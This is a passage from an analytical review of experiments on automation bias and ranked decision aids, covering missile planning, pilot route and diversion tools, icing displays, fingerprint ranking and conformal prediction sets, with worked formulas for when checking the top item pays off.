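Later studies examined an earlier stage, in which a planner matches missiles still aboard ships to a set of missions. According to a summary by Cummings and colleagues, Cummings and Bruni showed military personnel two kinds of planning display. One listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, with some simple filtering. The other showed the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the possible solutions. The users generally agreed that the detailed display was too much work, but felt that the graphical one lacked the detail they needed to understand the problem completely. Like Rummel's interviews, these preliminary reactions show what users wanted but did not measure how well they planned.

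In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues measured how people used such a tool. Their program, StrikeView, let a planner match missiles and missions by hand or ask the computer for a complete plan. Each missile had to have the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. A good plan also covered the most important missions, used missiles with a high probability of hitting and favored ships due back in port soon. The computer's plan always met the equipment and warhead requirements but was usually not the best one available, as the researchers told participants during training.

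Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, provided usable data. Each did two five-minute scenarios with more missions than missiles. One ran without interruption. In the other, a message arrived after three and a half minutes with orders to reverse the missions' order of priority, and the participant had the remaining minute and a half to make a new plan.

Participants asked for the computer's plan more often in the scenario with the late change. The odds of making more requests were about twice as high in that scenario, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. If half the participants would otherwise have asked for at least one plan, doubling the odds would raise that share to two thirds. The number of requests did not differ significantly in the first three and a half minutes, when the two scenarios were alike.

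Boussemart and colleagues attribute the increase to time pressure, but the new orders also made the existing plan obsolete. A planner under no time pressure might also ask for a new computer plan after such a change, because it would be a better starting point than a plan built for the opposite priorities. To isolate time pressure, the researchers could have reversed the priorities in both scenarios and allowed plenty of time in one.

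Participants used the computer more but still appear to have examined what it gave them. The researchers tracked three common sequences of actions, one of which was to set a criterion, ask for a plan and then evaluate the result. The three sequences made up about 85% of all interactions, and their frequency did not differ significantly between the scenarios. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate change in strategy, and Boussemart and colleagues suspect that participants had not had enough training to settle on a strategy.

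Overall performance did not differ significantly in the scenario with the late change. The pressure may have been too mild to affect performance, or the computer's help may have compensated for it.

Some participants said they refused to use the automatic plan because they did not know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that the change of orders affected these participants most. Several participants said afterwards that they should have asked for a new plan when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Time pressure can therefore also keep people from using an aid, at least when using it takes a deliberate step. A ranked list that is always on the screen avoids this problem, but users can't choose to form their own opinion before seeing it.

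An experienced Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer accepted the automatic plan as good enough and made limited changes to it. Another participant who trusted the algorithm got the highest score in the high-pressure scenario. After the new orders arrived, he asked for a plan and reassigned two missiles.

An anchored person also starts from the machine's answer and adjusts it a little. That approach worked here because the computer's plan always met the hard requirements and took little effort to improve. In the paper experiment, half the students got a recommendation that was wrong because of a fact outside the algorithm, and no small adjustment to its scores would have revealed the error. StrikeView never gave anyone a plan that broke the rules, so Boussemart and colleagues did not test whether people under pressure would have caught one.

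A related experiment with unmanned aircraft suggests that average scores can hide serious errors. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, each operator used one of four levels of automated help to manage four highly autonomous aircraft, which had to destroy a set of targets in limited time. Operators did best on several measures at the highest level, where the computer acted unless the operator stopped it, but that level also led to aircraft destroying friendly targets more often.

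## What happens when the top item is wrong

The Tomahawk students were less accurate when the ranking was wrong, but the experiment could not show whether the ranking had misled them or the problem was harder. Several experiments on other tasks are more informative because some participants faced the same cases without advice. If those participants did well and the people given wrong advice did badly, the advice is the likely cause.

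### A targeting task with right and wrong advice

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people decide which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Participants worked unaided or with one of four aids. An information display organized the data and left the choice to the participant. The other three were decision aids, which recommended many pairings of units and targets, a few, or only one. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

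When the aids were right, participants decided faster with them than without them. In the condition where the aids were 80% reliable, wrong output reduced accuracy more with the decision aids than with the information display. In the 60% condition, it reduced accuracy with both.

When an aid is right 80% of the time, people have a good reason to stop working out the answer themselves. With the information display, they still had to compare the pairings, so they had a chance to notice that something didn't fit. It is less clear why this advantage disappeared in the 60% condition. People may have spent so much effort doubting the display that they had less left for the decision.

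All three decision aids had this drawback, including the one that offered many pairings. A longer list gives the user more options, but he may still take the one the machine ranks first. With only 18 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between offering many options and offering one.

Trained people also do worse with imperfect aids. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. With an imperfect aid, their performance fell significantly. Performance tended to be worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, but the difference was marginal. If the difference is real, ranking a threat near the bottom of a list could be a greater problem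 than ranking a harmless aircraft near the top.

### A route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, recorded what people examined as well as what they chose. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, used a computer to change an aircraft's route around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three designs, with ten pilots per design:

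- **Sketching:** the pilot built a route point by point, and the computer calculated its fuel use and arrival time.
- **Suggestions on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestions:** the computer also proposed a route at the start of each case, using limits of no turbulence and no rain.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the third, an aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio and had thunderstorms across its path. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged, although a western route was safer. It suggested the eastern route because it treated the weather forecast as certain.

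One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of those who could request suggestions and four of the ten who got one automatically. One would expect this pattern if the suggestion misled people, but the numbers are small. The often quoted figure of 40% represents four pilots, and the difference between one in ten and four in ten could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about .30).

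The first case provides firmer evidence that suggestions affect choices, although the computer's route was reasonable. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions took that route, compared with two of the ten who could not. Most of the other eight flew farther from the storm.

Layton and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely pilots looked at the map. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg, so they zoomed in and saw that the shorter path passed close to the forecast storm. That made them consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who were shown a complete route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. The task didn't require them to zoom in, though they could have.

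#### Looking further and still choosing badly

Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion explored more than one general direction in detail, compared with only five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could request suggestions. If the researchers counted the automatic suggestion as one of the directions, a pilot who received it had to create only one more route to qualify, so the comparison may overstate how much more that group explored. Still, nearly all of them looked at an alternative, which means that accepting the suggestion without considering anything else doesn't seem to explain the third case.

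Several pilots went wrong in the same way. They saw the suggested eastern route, created a western one, and rejected it because they found moderate turbulence near its end. Having noticed no other option, they went back to the eastern route without considering whether the storms beside it might grow. One of these pilots said afterwards that the western route was preferable.

An officer with a ranked list could easily do the same. He might open track 4103, find it a little slower than an attacker should be, and return to 4102, the top item, without looking for a fault there. A record that he opened both tracks would make him look thorough, so researchers also need to know whether he looked for faults in the top item as carefully as in its rivals.

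The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route shows that people can make this mistake without any suggestion. He picked one point at a time, always avoiding the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation. They argue that how a design affects people depends on the details of the case.

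In the second case, pilots without suggestions did worse. Four of the ten flew south around a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern route. Three of the ten never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 19 went north. In the fourth case, which had few plausible routes, pilots' choices did not clearly differ between designs.

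The fixed order of the cases may also have contributed. The computer had already given pilots good routes twice before the third case. They had never seen it fail, and they'd had only a short training session to learn how it worked.

### What is wrong, or what to do about it

In air defense, a threat list describes the situation and a weapon list recommends an action. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two aids for aircraft icing that differed in much the same way. A status display showed where ice had formed, and a command display told the pilot how to respond. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are close to opposite, so the right action for one can make the other worse.

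Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the icing system, describe the experiment. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Nine had the status display, nine the command display and nine neither. Eight approaches involved ice on the wings, eight ice on the tail, and four no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

| Information | Approaches with a stall |
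|---|---|
| No display | 30% |
| Accurate display | 18% |
| Inaccurate display | 89% |

These figures combine results from both kinds of display. According to Sarter and Schroeder, wrong information was especially harmful with the command display and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. Pilots with the status display still had to work out what to do, which may have given them a chance to notice that the aircraft was not behaving as the display indicated.

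Combining the figures for right and wrong information gives a stall rate of about 39% for a display that is right 70% of the time, so pilots seem to have stalled more often with the displays than without them. Wrong information raised the stall rate by 59 percentage points, nearly five times the 12-point reduction from right information.

The two accounts of the experiment make somewhat different recommendations. Sarter and Schroeder favor status displays in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add that a command display may be better when someone has to act immediately, even if it is sometimes wrong. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or when there is time to think. By that reasoning, a missile a few seconds away would call for a command display, and an unidentified aircraft ten minutes away would call for a status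 display. The choice is difficult when there is little time and a mistake would be very serious, as was the case for the Vincennes crew.

### Three explanations and how to test them

Anchoring and reduced checking could each explain why an officer picks the wrong track from the top of a list. The officer might also read from the top, as people do with any list, and stop at the first track that looks dangerous enough.

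An officer can habitually read a list from the top without trusting the machine. He might do the same with a list sorted by track number or printed on paper. If this habit is the main problem, making the algorithm's limits clearer won't help much, because he isn't relying on the algorithm.

Swapping the order without changing the items shows how much position matters. In the frigate example, tracks 4102 and 4103 have almost equal threat values. Suppose 70% of officers choose 4102 when it is first, but only 45% choose it when 4103 is first. The tracks and the evidence are the same, so the order accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. The swap doesn't show why position matters, because anchoring, reduced checking and reading from the top would all favor whichever track is first.

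An experimenter can learn more by combining the swap with other changes:

| Test | Anchoring | Reduced checking | Reading from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record which tracks officers open | Several, often including the right one | Few | In screen order, up to the first acceptable one |
| Make officers open every track before choosing | Top track keeps its advantage | Advantage shrinks | Advantage shrinks |
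| Tell officers that the order is arbitrary | Some advantage may remain | Advantage disappears | Advantage remains |
| Mark the machine's choice on line 3 of an arbitrary list | Favors whichever track officers notice first | Favors line 3 | Favors line 1 |

No single row separates all three explanations. For example, if the top line loses its advantage when officers have to open every track, they could have been relying on the machine or just stopping early. Telling them that the order is arbitrary would help separate those two. More than one explanation can also apply to the same officer, particularly if he trusts the machine when he is busy and checks it when he isn't.

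Eye tracking is useful when all the evidence is on one screen and officers don't have to open anything. It can show whether an officer looked at the altitude of the second track, when, and for how long. But an officer can look straight at a number while thinking about something else, so eye tracking can't show whether he understood what he saw.

The flight planning experiment nearly separated anchoring from one kind of reduced checking, because the researchers recorded which routes pilots explored. The pilots who rejected the western route had looked at an alternative, so a failure to look at one can't explain their choice. But they seem to have checked the computer's route too little. Whether to call this anchoring or reduced checking is partly a matter of definition, and settling it would require an experiment that records the checks on each option separately.

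### Moving the right answer down the list

*In Google We Trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked students' eyes as they looked at search results. Some students saw the results in the normal order, some with the first two swapped, and some in reverse. The students strongly favored links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. When the order was worse, they examined the results more closely but were still less successful.

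Reduced checking does not fully explain the students' choices, much as in the storm case. Students seem to have noticed that the search results were poor and looked harder, but the order still affected what they chose. The experiment does not cleanly separate trust in the search engine from the habit of reading downward, since people using a search page have reasons for both.

Air defense is very different from web search. Someone who clicks on a bad link can go back and lose only a few seconds, so it makes sense to try the first plausible one. The students also had years of experience with a search engine that usually puts useful pages near the top. Officers would presumably be more careful before firing a missile, but the experiment can't show how much more.

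Fingerprint examination is a closer comparison because the users are experts and their mistakes are serious. A computer can search a database for prints similar to one found at a crime scene and list them in order of likeness. An examiner then compares them with the print from the scene. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. Each list had 15 prints, for 55,200 comparisons in all.

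The matching print's position in the list affected how often fingerprint examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to identify the wrong person from a print near the top, even when the right print was further down.

The examiners thought they were doing ordinary work, so inexperience or an artificial laboratory setting can't easily explain their mistakes. This makes the study the best evidence from outside the military that an item's rank on a list affects expert judgment. But it doesn't give an error rate that designers could apply to threat lists. Unlike a fingerprint, an aircraft moves while an officer studies it, other people report on it, and its place on the list can change. The officer also has to decide which of several real threats to deal with first, while examiners judge each print separately.

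People can also show a position effect when they are reasoning well. If the matching print is usually near the top in ordinary work, fingerprint examiners have a statistical reason to expect it there. They make more mistakes when researchers move it because they have lost a pattern that used to help them. But examiners are supposed to judge the prints themselves, and a court may assume that they did so without help from the ranking.

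### Time pressure and experience

Recent experiments on reliance have mostly used one recommendation at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about ranked lists. Their results on time pressure are mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. Computer advice improved the experts' performance overall. The researchers also report a 7% rate of automation bias, which they counted when wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct first estimate.

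Time pressure did not make this happen more often, so the result does not support the common claim that hurried people defer to machines more readily. It did seem to make the effect more severe when it happened. The design may have hidden some of the effect of time pressure, because the experts had examined the image and made an estimate before they saw the advice. An officer who sees a ranking first can skip that step, so time pressure might affect him more.

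Using logic puzzles, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that time pressure changed which kinds of assistance were most useful. People who tended to rely too much on the computer also used the assistance differently from people who did not. An average across a crew could therefore hide the difference between an officer who checks everything and one who accepts the top item.

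Experience with computers may not steadily reduce people's reliance on an aid. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People with the least background in artificial intelligence (AI) were slightly averse to advice from AI. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. A short course on an aid might therefore increase reliance on it before improving judgment.

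These participants were members of the public who differed in how much they knew about artificial intelligence. Knowledge of the task itself could have a different effect, as it may have for the Navy users who spot-checked the dimming algorithm. But the airline pilots also knew their task well, and some still accepted the route between the storms.

### When it pays to follow the list

Following the top item is often sensible, even when there is some evidence against it. Suppose the top track is the right choice nine times in ten, and an officer then hears a report that is five times as likely if the top track is wrong as if it is right. The odds in favor of the top track fall from 9:1 to 9:5, so it still has a 64% chance of being right. If the officer follows the list, an experimenter who knows the list is wrong might record the choice as automation bias, even though the officer weighed the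 report correctly.

A 64% chance is enough for him to decide which track to look at first, but it would be far too low to justify shooting down an aircraft that might be an airliner.

Whether a crew should have an aid at all depends, as with the Tomahawk ranking, on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose that accuracy is $c$ with right advice, $w$ with wrong advice and $u$ without advice. If the aid is right in a fraction $r$ of cases, average accuracy with it is $cr + w(1-r)$. This equals $u$ at the break-even point

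$$r^* = \frac{u-w}{c-w}$$

For example, if officers choose correctly 95% of the time when the aid's advice is right, 60% when it is wrong and 85% without the aid, the aid improves average accuracy only if its advice is right more than about 71% of the time.

A display that helps people recover from wrong advice lowers the break-even point, which is how often the advice must be right to help on average. A less reliable algorithm can then be worth having. The stall rates from the icing experiment give a break-even point of about 83%, but the displays were right only 70% of the time, so they did more harm than good on average.

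The three accuracies may change as the aid improves. The targeting experiment suggests that people rely more on a decision aid when it is usually right, so $w$ could fall as $r$ rises. In the example, even if $w$ fell from 60% to 30%, average accuracy would stay above 90% with an aid that was right 96% of the time. The crew would be more accurate overall but much less able to handle the 4% of cases where the aid is wrong.

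#### Errors that come together

Average accuracy is a poor guide if the aid fails mainly in the cases where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose a crew makes 1,000 decisions, 950 of them ordinary and 50 unusual. The unusual cases might involve a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or intelligence that the program can't use. The aid is always right in the ordinary cases but in only 20% of the unusual ones, so it is right 96% of the time overall. With the accuracies from the first example, the expected numbers of mistakes are as follows.

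| | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without the aid | 142.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
| Mistakes with the aid | 47.5 | 16.5 | 64 |

The aid prevents more than half of all mistakes, but it more than doubles the number in unusual cases. If all mistakes are equally serious, the crew should use it. If a mistake in an unusual case is more than about 11 times as serious as one in an ordinary case, the crew would do better without it. Shooting down an airliner is plausibly far more than 11 times as serious as sending a warning to the wrong aircraft first.

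The example assumes that unaided officers are as accurate in unusual cases as in ordinary ones. They may well be less accurate, which would make the aid look better by comparison. A crew that could tell unusual cases from ordinary ones could also use the aid only in ordinary cases. But telling them apart is hard when the display omits the unusual fact, as with the transponder, because the case then looks ordinary.

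An accident with a different kind of machine list shows what crews can do when they recognize that a case is unusual. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that lost an engine after takeoff from Singapore in 2010. Debris damaged many of its systems. For more than 90 minutes, the crew responded to a long series of alerts on a display, with instructions for each one. The instructions often called for repeating the same actions, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance.

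The display's logic could not account for the whole situation. The crew eventually stopped following the list, worked out which systems still functioned, and landed safely. The pilots could tell from the number of alerts that the failure was unusual, and they had time to change their approach. The officers of the Vincennes had far less time, and the reports they heard would have fitted an ordinary attack.

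## Unranked lists and lists with probabilities or reasons

If people make mistakes because they accept the top item on a list, a designer can remove the ranking, or keep it and show how reliable it is. Researchers have tried both, mostly with pilots and members of the public rather than naval crews.

### What a bare rank hides

In the frigate example, tracks 4102 and 4103 are nearly tied at the top of the list. Suppose 4103 turns away and its threat value drops from 5.9 to 3.0. That is still just above 4105 at 2.9, so the list shows the same five tracks in the same order. But the first line is now much safer to act on. For illustration, say the probability that 4102 is the right track to deal with first has risen from 55% to 95%.

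An officer needs this probability to decide whether to check the top item before acting on it. A check is worth making when

$$(1-p)\times d\times L > c$$

- $p$ is the probability that the top item is right.
- $d$ is the chance that the check reveals the error if the top item is wrong.
- $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong top item.
- $c$ is the cost of the check, in the same units as $L$.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. If $d$ is 0.8, $L$ is 100 and $c$ is 5, checking a top item at 95% prevents an average loss of 4, which is less than $c$. Checking one at 55% prevents an average loss of 36, so the officer should check it. The threshold is about 94%.

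The formula assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss, and that a check never leads the officer to abandon a right choice. The threshold for checking also depends on the stakes. If the top track might be an airliner and $L$ is 1,000, even the item at 95% deserves a check. If the aircraft is so close that checking itself causes a loss of 40, neither item deserves a check at the original stakes.

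How much the officer gains from seeing $p$ depends mainly on the loss that checking itself causes. Suppose half of all top items are at 95% and half are at 55%, and he sees only the ranks but knows that the list is right 75% of the time. A check then prevents an average loss of 20. If checking causes a loss of 5, he should check every time, for an average net gain of 15 per decision. With the probabilities on the screen, he would check only the 55% half, for an average net gain of 15.5, which is hardly better.

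If each check lowers his payoff by 25, he should never check when he has only the overall figure, so he gains nothing. With the probabilities, he would check the uncertain half and gain 5.5 on average. Probabilities are therefore more useful on a ship, where checks can be slow, than in a simulator, where checking takes a click.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, made a similar comparison between an overall figure and a figure for each case. They tested a neural network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other received continual updates on the aid's confidence.

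Pilots with the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The status display in Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing experiment gave no advice, whereas an aid with updated confidence gives advice and warns the pilot when that advice is doubtful.

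Part of the benefit came from people changing their first decision, which a naval officer can't always do. He can stop illuminating an aircraft with radar or follow a warning with a friendlier message, but he usually can't take back a missile he has fired. When a decision can't be reversed, low confidence can help only if it changes his first response.

### Words or pictures

A designer must also decide how to show uncertainty. Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, gave people four problems that showed uncertainty either in words or as a graphic. The researchers varied the noise in the ocean and how well the information behind the display modeled the environment.

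The graphic improved range estimates only when the noise was high and the model was sound. This makes sense because with little noise there is less uncertainty to show, and with a poor model the graphic presumably shows the wrong amount. People's confidence did not reliably differ between the displays, so their confidence ratings would not have shown which display was more useful.

An uncertain range can be drawn on a map as a long or short smear, but a threat level has no natural shape. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using the words "high", "medium" and "low", which air defense officers preferred to numbers.

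### When the probability is wrong

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things turn out to be true. For example, about 80% of the top items marked 80% should be right. Many programs produce numbers that look like probabilities but are not calibrated. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, point out that the scores of modern neural networks are generally not calibrated without further work.

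A badly calibrated probability can do more harm than a bare rank. In the earlier case, each check carries a penalty of 5, and half of the top items are really at 55%. If the display puts 95% beside every top item and the officer believes it, he will never check, and he loses the average gain of 15 he would have made with no probabilities. If it shows 55% beside every item instead, he will check them all and lose only 0.5 compared with accurate figures.

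Too little confidence isn't always the safer error, though. If each check means a loss of 25, the same display would lead him to accept that loss every time to prevent an average loss of 20. A designer who deliberately understates the probabilities is betting that the loss from each check is small.

Calibration is also hard to test for threats. If 20 top items are each marked 95%, one should be wrong on average. If the true figure were 90%, two would be wrong on average, and 20 cases are too few to tell the difference. Simulated attacks can supply more cases, but the figures are then accurate only if real attackers behave like the simulated ones.

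### What reasons did to checking

NASA researchers studied probabilities and reasons together using the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a program that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination. It ranks possible airports by weather, runway length, crosswind, terrain and other factors. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots use the program while acting as ground dispatchers. Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure and diverted six aircraft in each.

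The recommendation came in one of three forms:

- **Baseline:** the recommended airport and runway, with basic facts such as the distance.
- **Value:** the same, plus the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt.
- **Logic:** the same as Value, plus statements about the weather and other factors behind the recommendation.

The pilots could look up the underlying weather broadcasts and airport charts in every version. They trusted the program most when it gave full reasons and least when it gave none. They checked the broadcasts or charts in 61% to 65% of cases with the bare recommendation, but in only 28% to 44% with the probability or the full reasons.

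Most of this reduction seems to have come from the probability. The researchers found no significant difference in checking between the Value and Logic versions, and concluded that the statements of reasons had little or no effect on whether pilots checked.

Sadler and colleagues interpret the results as favorable to explanation, and they may be right. The program always recommended the best option its algorithm could find, so by that standard the skipped checks would have found nothing wrong. But skipping checks would presumably be harmful when a recommendation was wrong, and the experiment included no wrong recommendations. They also write in their abstract that pilots accepted more recommendations as the explanation became fuller, although the effect was not statistically significant.

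#### The chance of success and the chance of being right

The researchers made three of the six aircraft in each scenario high-risk. Even at the best airport, these aircraft had only a 40% to 65% chance of landing at the first attempt, compared with at least 80% for the other three.

When pilots saw a low risk, they explored other airports for 37% or 38% of aircraft, compared with 74% when they saw no risk figure. When they saw a high risk, they explored other airports for 76% to 78% of aircraft, about as often as with no risk figure, but they verified the underlying data less often. They seem to have believed the program's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best airport.

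That was a sensible reading of the number, because someone who sees a 55% chance of landing at one airport can't tell from it whether another airport offers 70%. In the formula for checking, $p$ is the probability that the top item is the right choice. This differs from the probability that the choice will succeed, because in a bad situation even the best option can have a low chance of success.

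A weapon list has the same ambiguity. In the frigate example, missile B has an 80% chance of a hit, but an officer who sees only that figure can't tell whether to consider other missiles. If he also sees that missile A has a 75% chance and missile C can't reach the target, he knows that B is best by this measure and by how much. A designer who shows the chance of success should show it for every serious candidate.

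#### Reasons an operator can adjust

In a later version of the same program, the operator could see and change the weight of each factor. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues give an example with an ill passenger. The program ranked Cheyenne above Denver, although Denver was closer, because Cheyenne's airport was only three nautical miles from a trauma center. An operator who cared more about flying time could raise its weight and run the ranking again.

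Four dispatchers and two pilots used this version and a plainer one that also ranked the airports. All six preferred the fuller version. They were also more confident in the diversions they chose with it, rating their confidence 7.83 out of 9 on average, compared with 6.33 for the plainer one. They rated the program's own recommendations higher too, but not significantly.

The ratings do not show whether the diversions were better. The fuller version also had electronic checklists, so the preference can't be attributed to the visible weights alone. In air defense, adjustable weights would address one complaint from Rummel's officers, who said the right order depends on the region and the political situation.

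#### Reasons to doubt the advice

A study that included wrong advice gives more support to explaining recommendations. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, 17 participants replanned the routes of simulated reconnaissance aircraft and other intelligence assets. They worked by hand, with a decision aid, or with a similar aid that also showed the mission's context. The aid was right 80% of the time. When it was right, participants covered significantly more of what they were supposed to observe than they did by hand. Wrong advice made their performance worse, but showing the context made up part of the loss.

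Context may have helped here because it showed the state of factors that affect how reliable the recommendation is, so it could warn people that the advice was doubtful. NASA's statements mostly supported the recommendation they came with. For track 4102, "hostile origin, low and fast" is a reason for ranking it first, while "origin known from one report, 20 minutes old" is a reason to check that ranking. A display that gives only reasons for its ranking could make a wrong ranking more convincing.

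This is an inference from two quite different tasks, and the retasking study was small, with 17 participants. Applying it also requires a designer to know in advance what makes the advice unreliable, such as the age of a report, because a display can't show a factor that nobody thought to include.

### Support before the decision

Airline pilots think about where they could land long before anything goes wrong, much as a naval crew follows tracks before it has to act on one. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared a ranked list that appears in an emergency with help that is available throughout the flight. They divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight:

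- **Plain table:** the nearby airports with their weather, runways and fuel figures, sorted by flying time and available only in an emergency.
- **Recommendations:** the same table in an emergency, but sorted by the program's rating, with up to three recommended airports and colored highlights for possible problems.
- **Continuous support:** the table with highlights throughout the flight, and no recommendations.
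- **Both:** continuous support in normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

Each pilot faced three emergencies in the same order. The first was an engine failure, for which the program recommended a good airport. The second was a passenger's heart attack over the sea, for which it recommended Casablanca. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain table, although the researchers had expected pilots to dislike the recommendation.

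In the third, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The program recommended Hanover, which looked like a natural substitute, but other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too and could fill it. The program did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| Group | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
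|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The difference between recommendations and the plain table was significant (p = .02), but correcting for the three comparisons with the plain table would raise the p-value to about .06. Unlike in the Tomahawk experiment, a harder problem can't explain the result, because the pilots with the plain table faced the same closure and the same missing fact. Time pressure can't explain it either, because the aircraft had plenty of time.

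The recommendations came with highlights showing how each airport met the program's criteria, but the highlights did not include the missing fact and did not prevent the error. The Tomahawk ranking had the same weakness because there was some intelligence it could not use.

#### Hints can also bias

Continuous support looks better than recommendations in the table, but the difference between four in eight and six in eight could easily be due to chance. The highlights alone also seem to have influenced some pilots. Berlin was a sound alternative to Hanover, but its runway was slightly wet and the program marked this in red. Pilots said that the wetness didn't matter, yet several found the red hard to ignore. Pilots using the plain table mentioned the wet runway only briefly or not at all.

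Formatting can give an unranked list an order. If track 4105 is red and the others are gray, it is in effect ranked first, wherever it appears on the screen.

#### How much time each kind of help saved

After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations alone decided an average of 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .066). Pilots with continuous support decided 99 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, and pilots with both decided 119 seconds sooner. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but the evidence was again weak (p = .073). The designs did not clearly differ in the third case.

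These results suggest that a ranking is not the only way to save time. Pilots with continuous support had often prepared a plan before the emergency, so they could act on it or use the recommendation to confirm it. Pilots who saw the recommendation first had to work backward from it to check it. Preparation helped less after the Hamburg closure, because pilots had mostly planned for an emergency that would force them to land quickly.

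#### What pilots wanted explained

Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided. All the pilots accepted the hints, but opinions on recommendations were divided: 17 found them helpful or suggested adding them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

Only three wondered why the program had recommended a particular airport. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the program's figures covered, such as whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve. Naval officers may well have similar questions. An officer who reads "4 minutes" beside an aircraft needs to know whether that is the time until it arrives or until it can release a weapon.

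Some pilots edited the criteria to see how the recommendations changed. When their favorite airport was missing, they relaxed criteria they thought unimportant and took it as confirmation if the airport then appeared. An officer who can adjust the weights behind a list can easily make the same mistake, because a list he has tuned to match his own judgment is no longer an independent check on it.

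### Sets without an order

Another approach is to show a prediction set, which contains every answer that a model scores as plausible enough. The set gets longer as the model's uncertainty increases. It resembles a filtered list, but the filter is the model's uncertainty rather than a hard constraint such as range.

The usual method, conformal prediction, calibrates the filter on past cases with known answers. For example, the designer of a program that identifies aircraft might want the right identity to be in the set at least 90% of the time.

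1. The program goes through, say, 99 past aircraft. For each one, it subtracts the score that the model gave to the true identity from 1. A large result means that the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose this is 0.7.
3. For a new aircraft, it subtracts each identity's score from 1 and keeps those below the cutoff. Here it keeps every identity with a score above 0.3.

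If the model scores a new aircraft 0.85 for airliner, 0.10 for bomber and 0.05 for patrol aircraft, the prediction set is "airliner". If the scores are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the set is "airliner or bomber". Scores of 0.65, 0.31 and 0.04 would also give "airliner or bomber", although airliner is then much more plausible than bomber. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set gives no measure of which members are more credible.

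#### Sized sets against fixed sets

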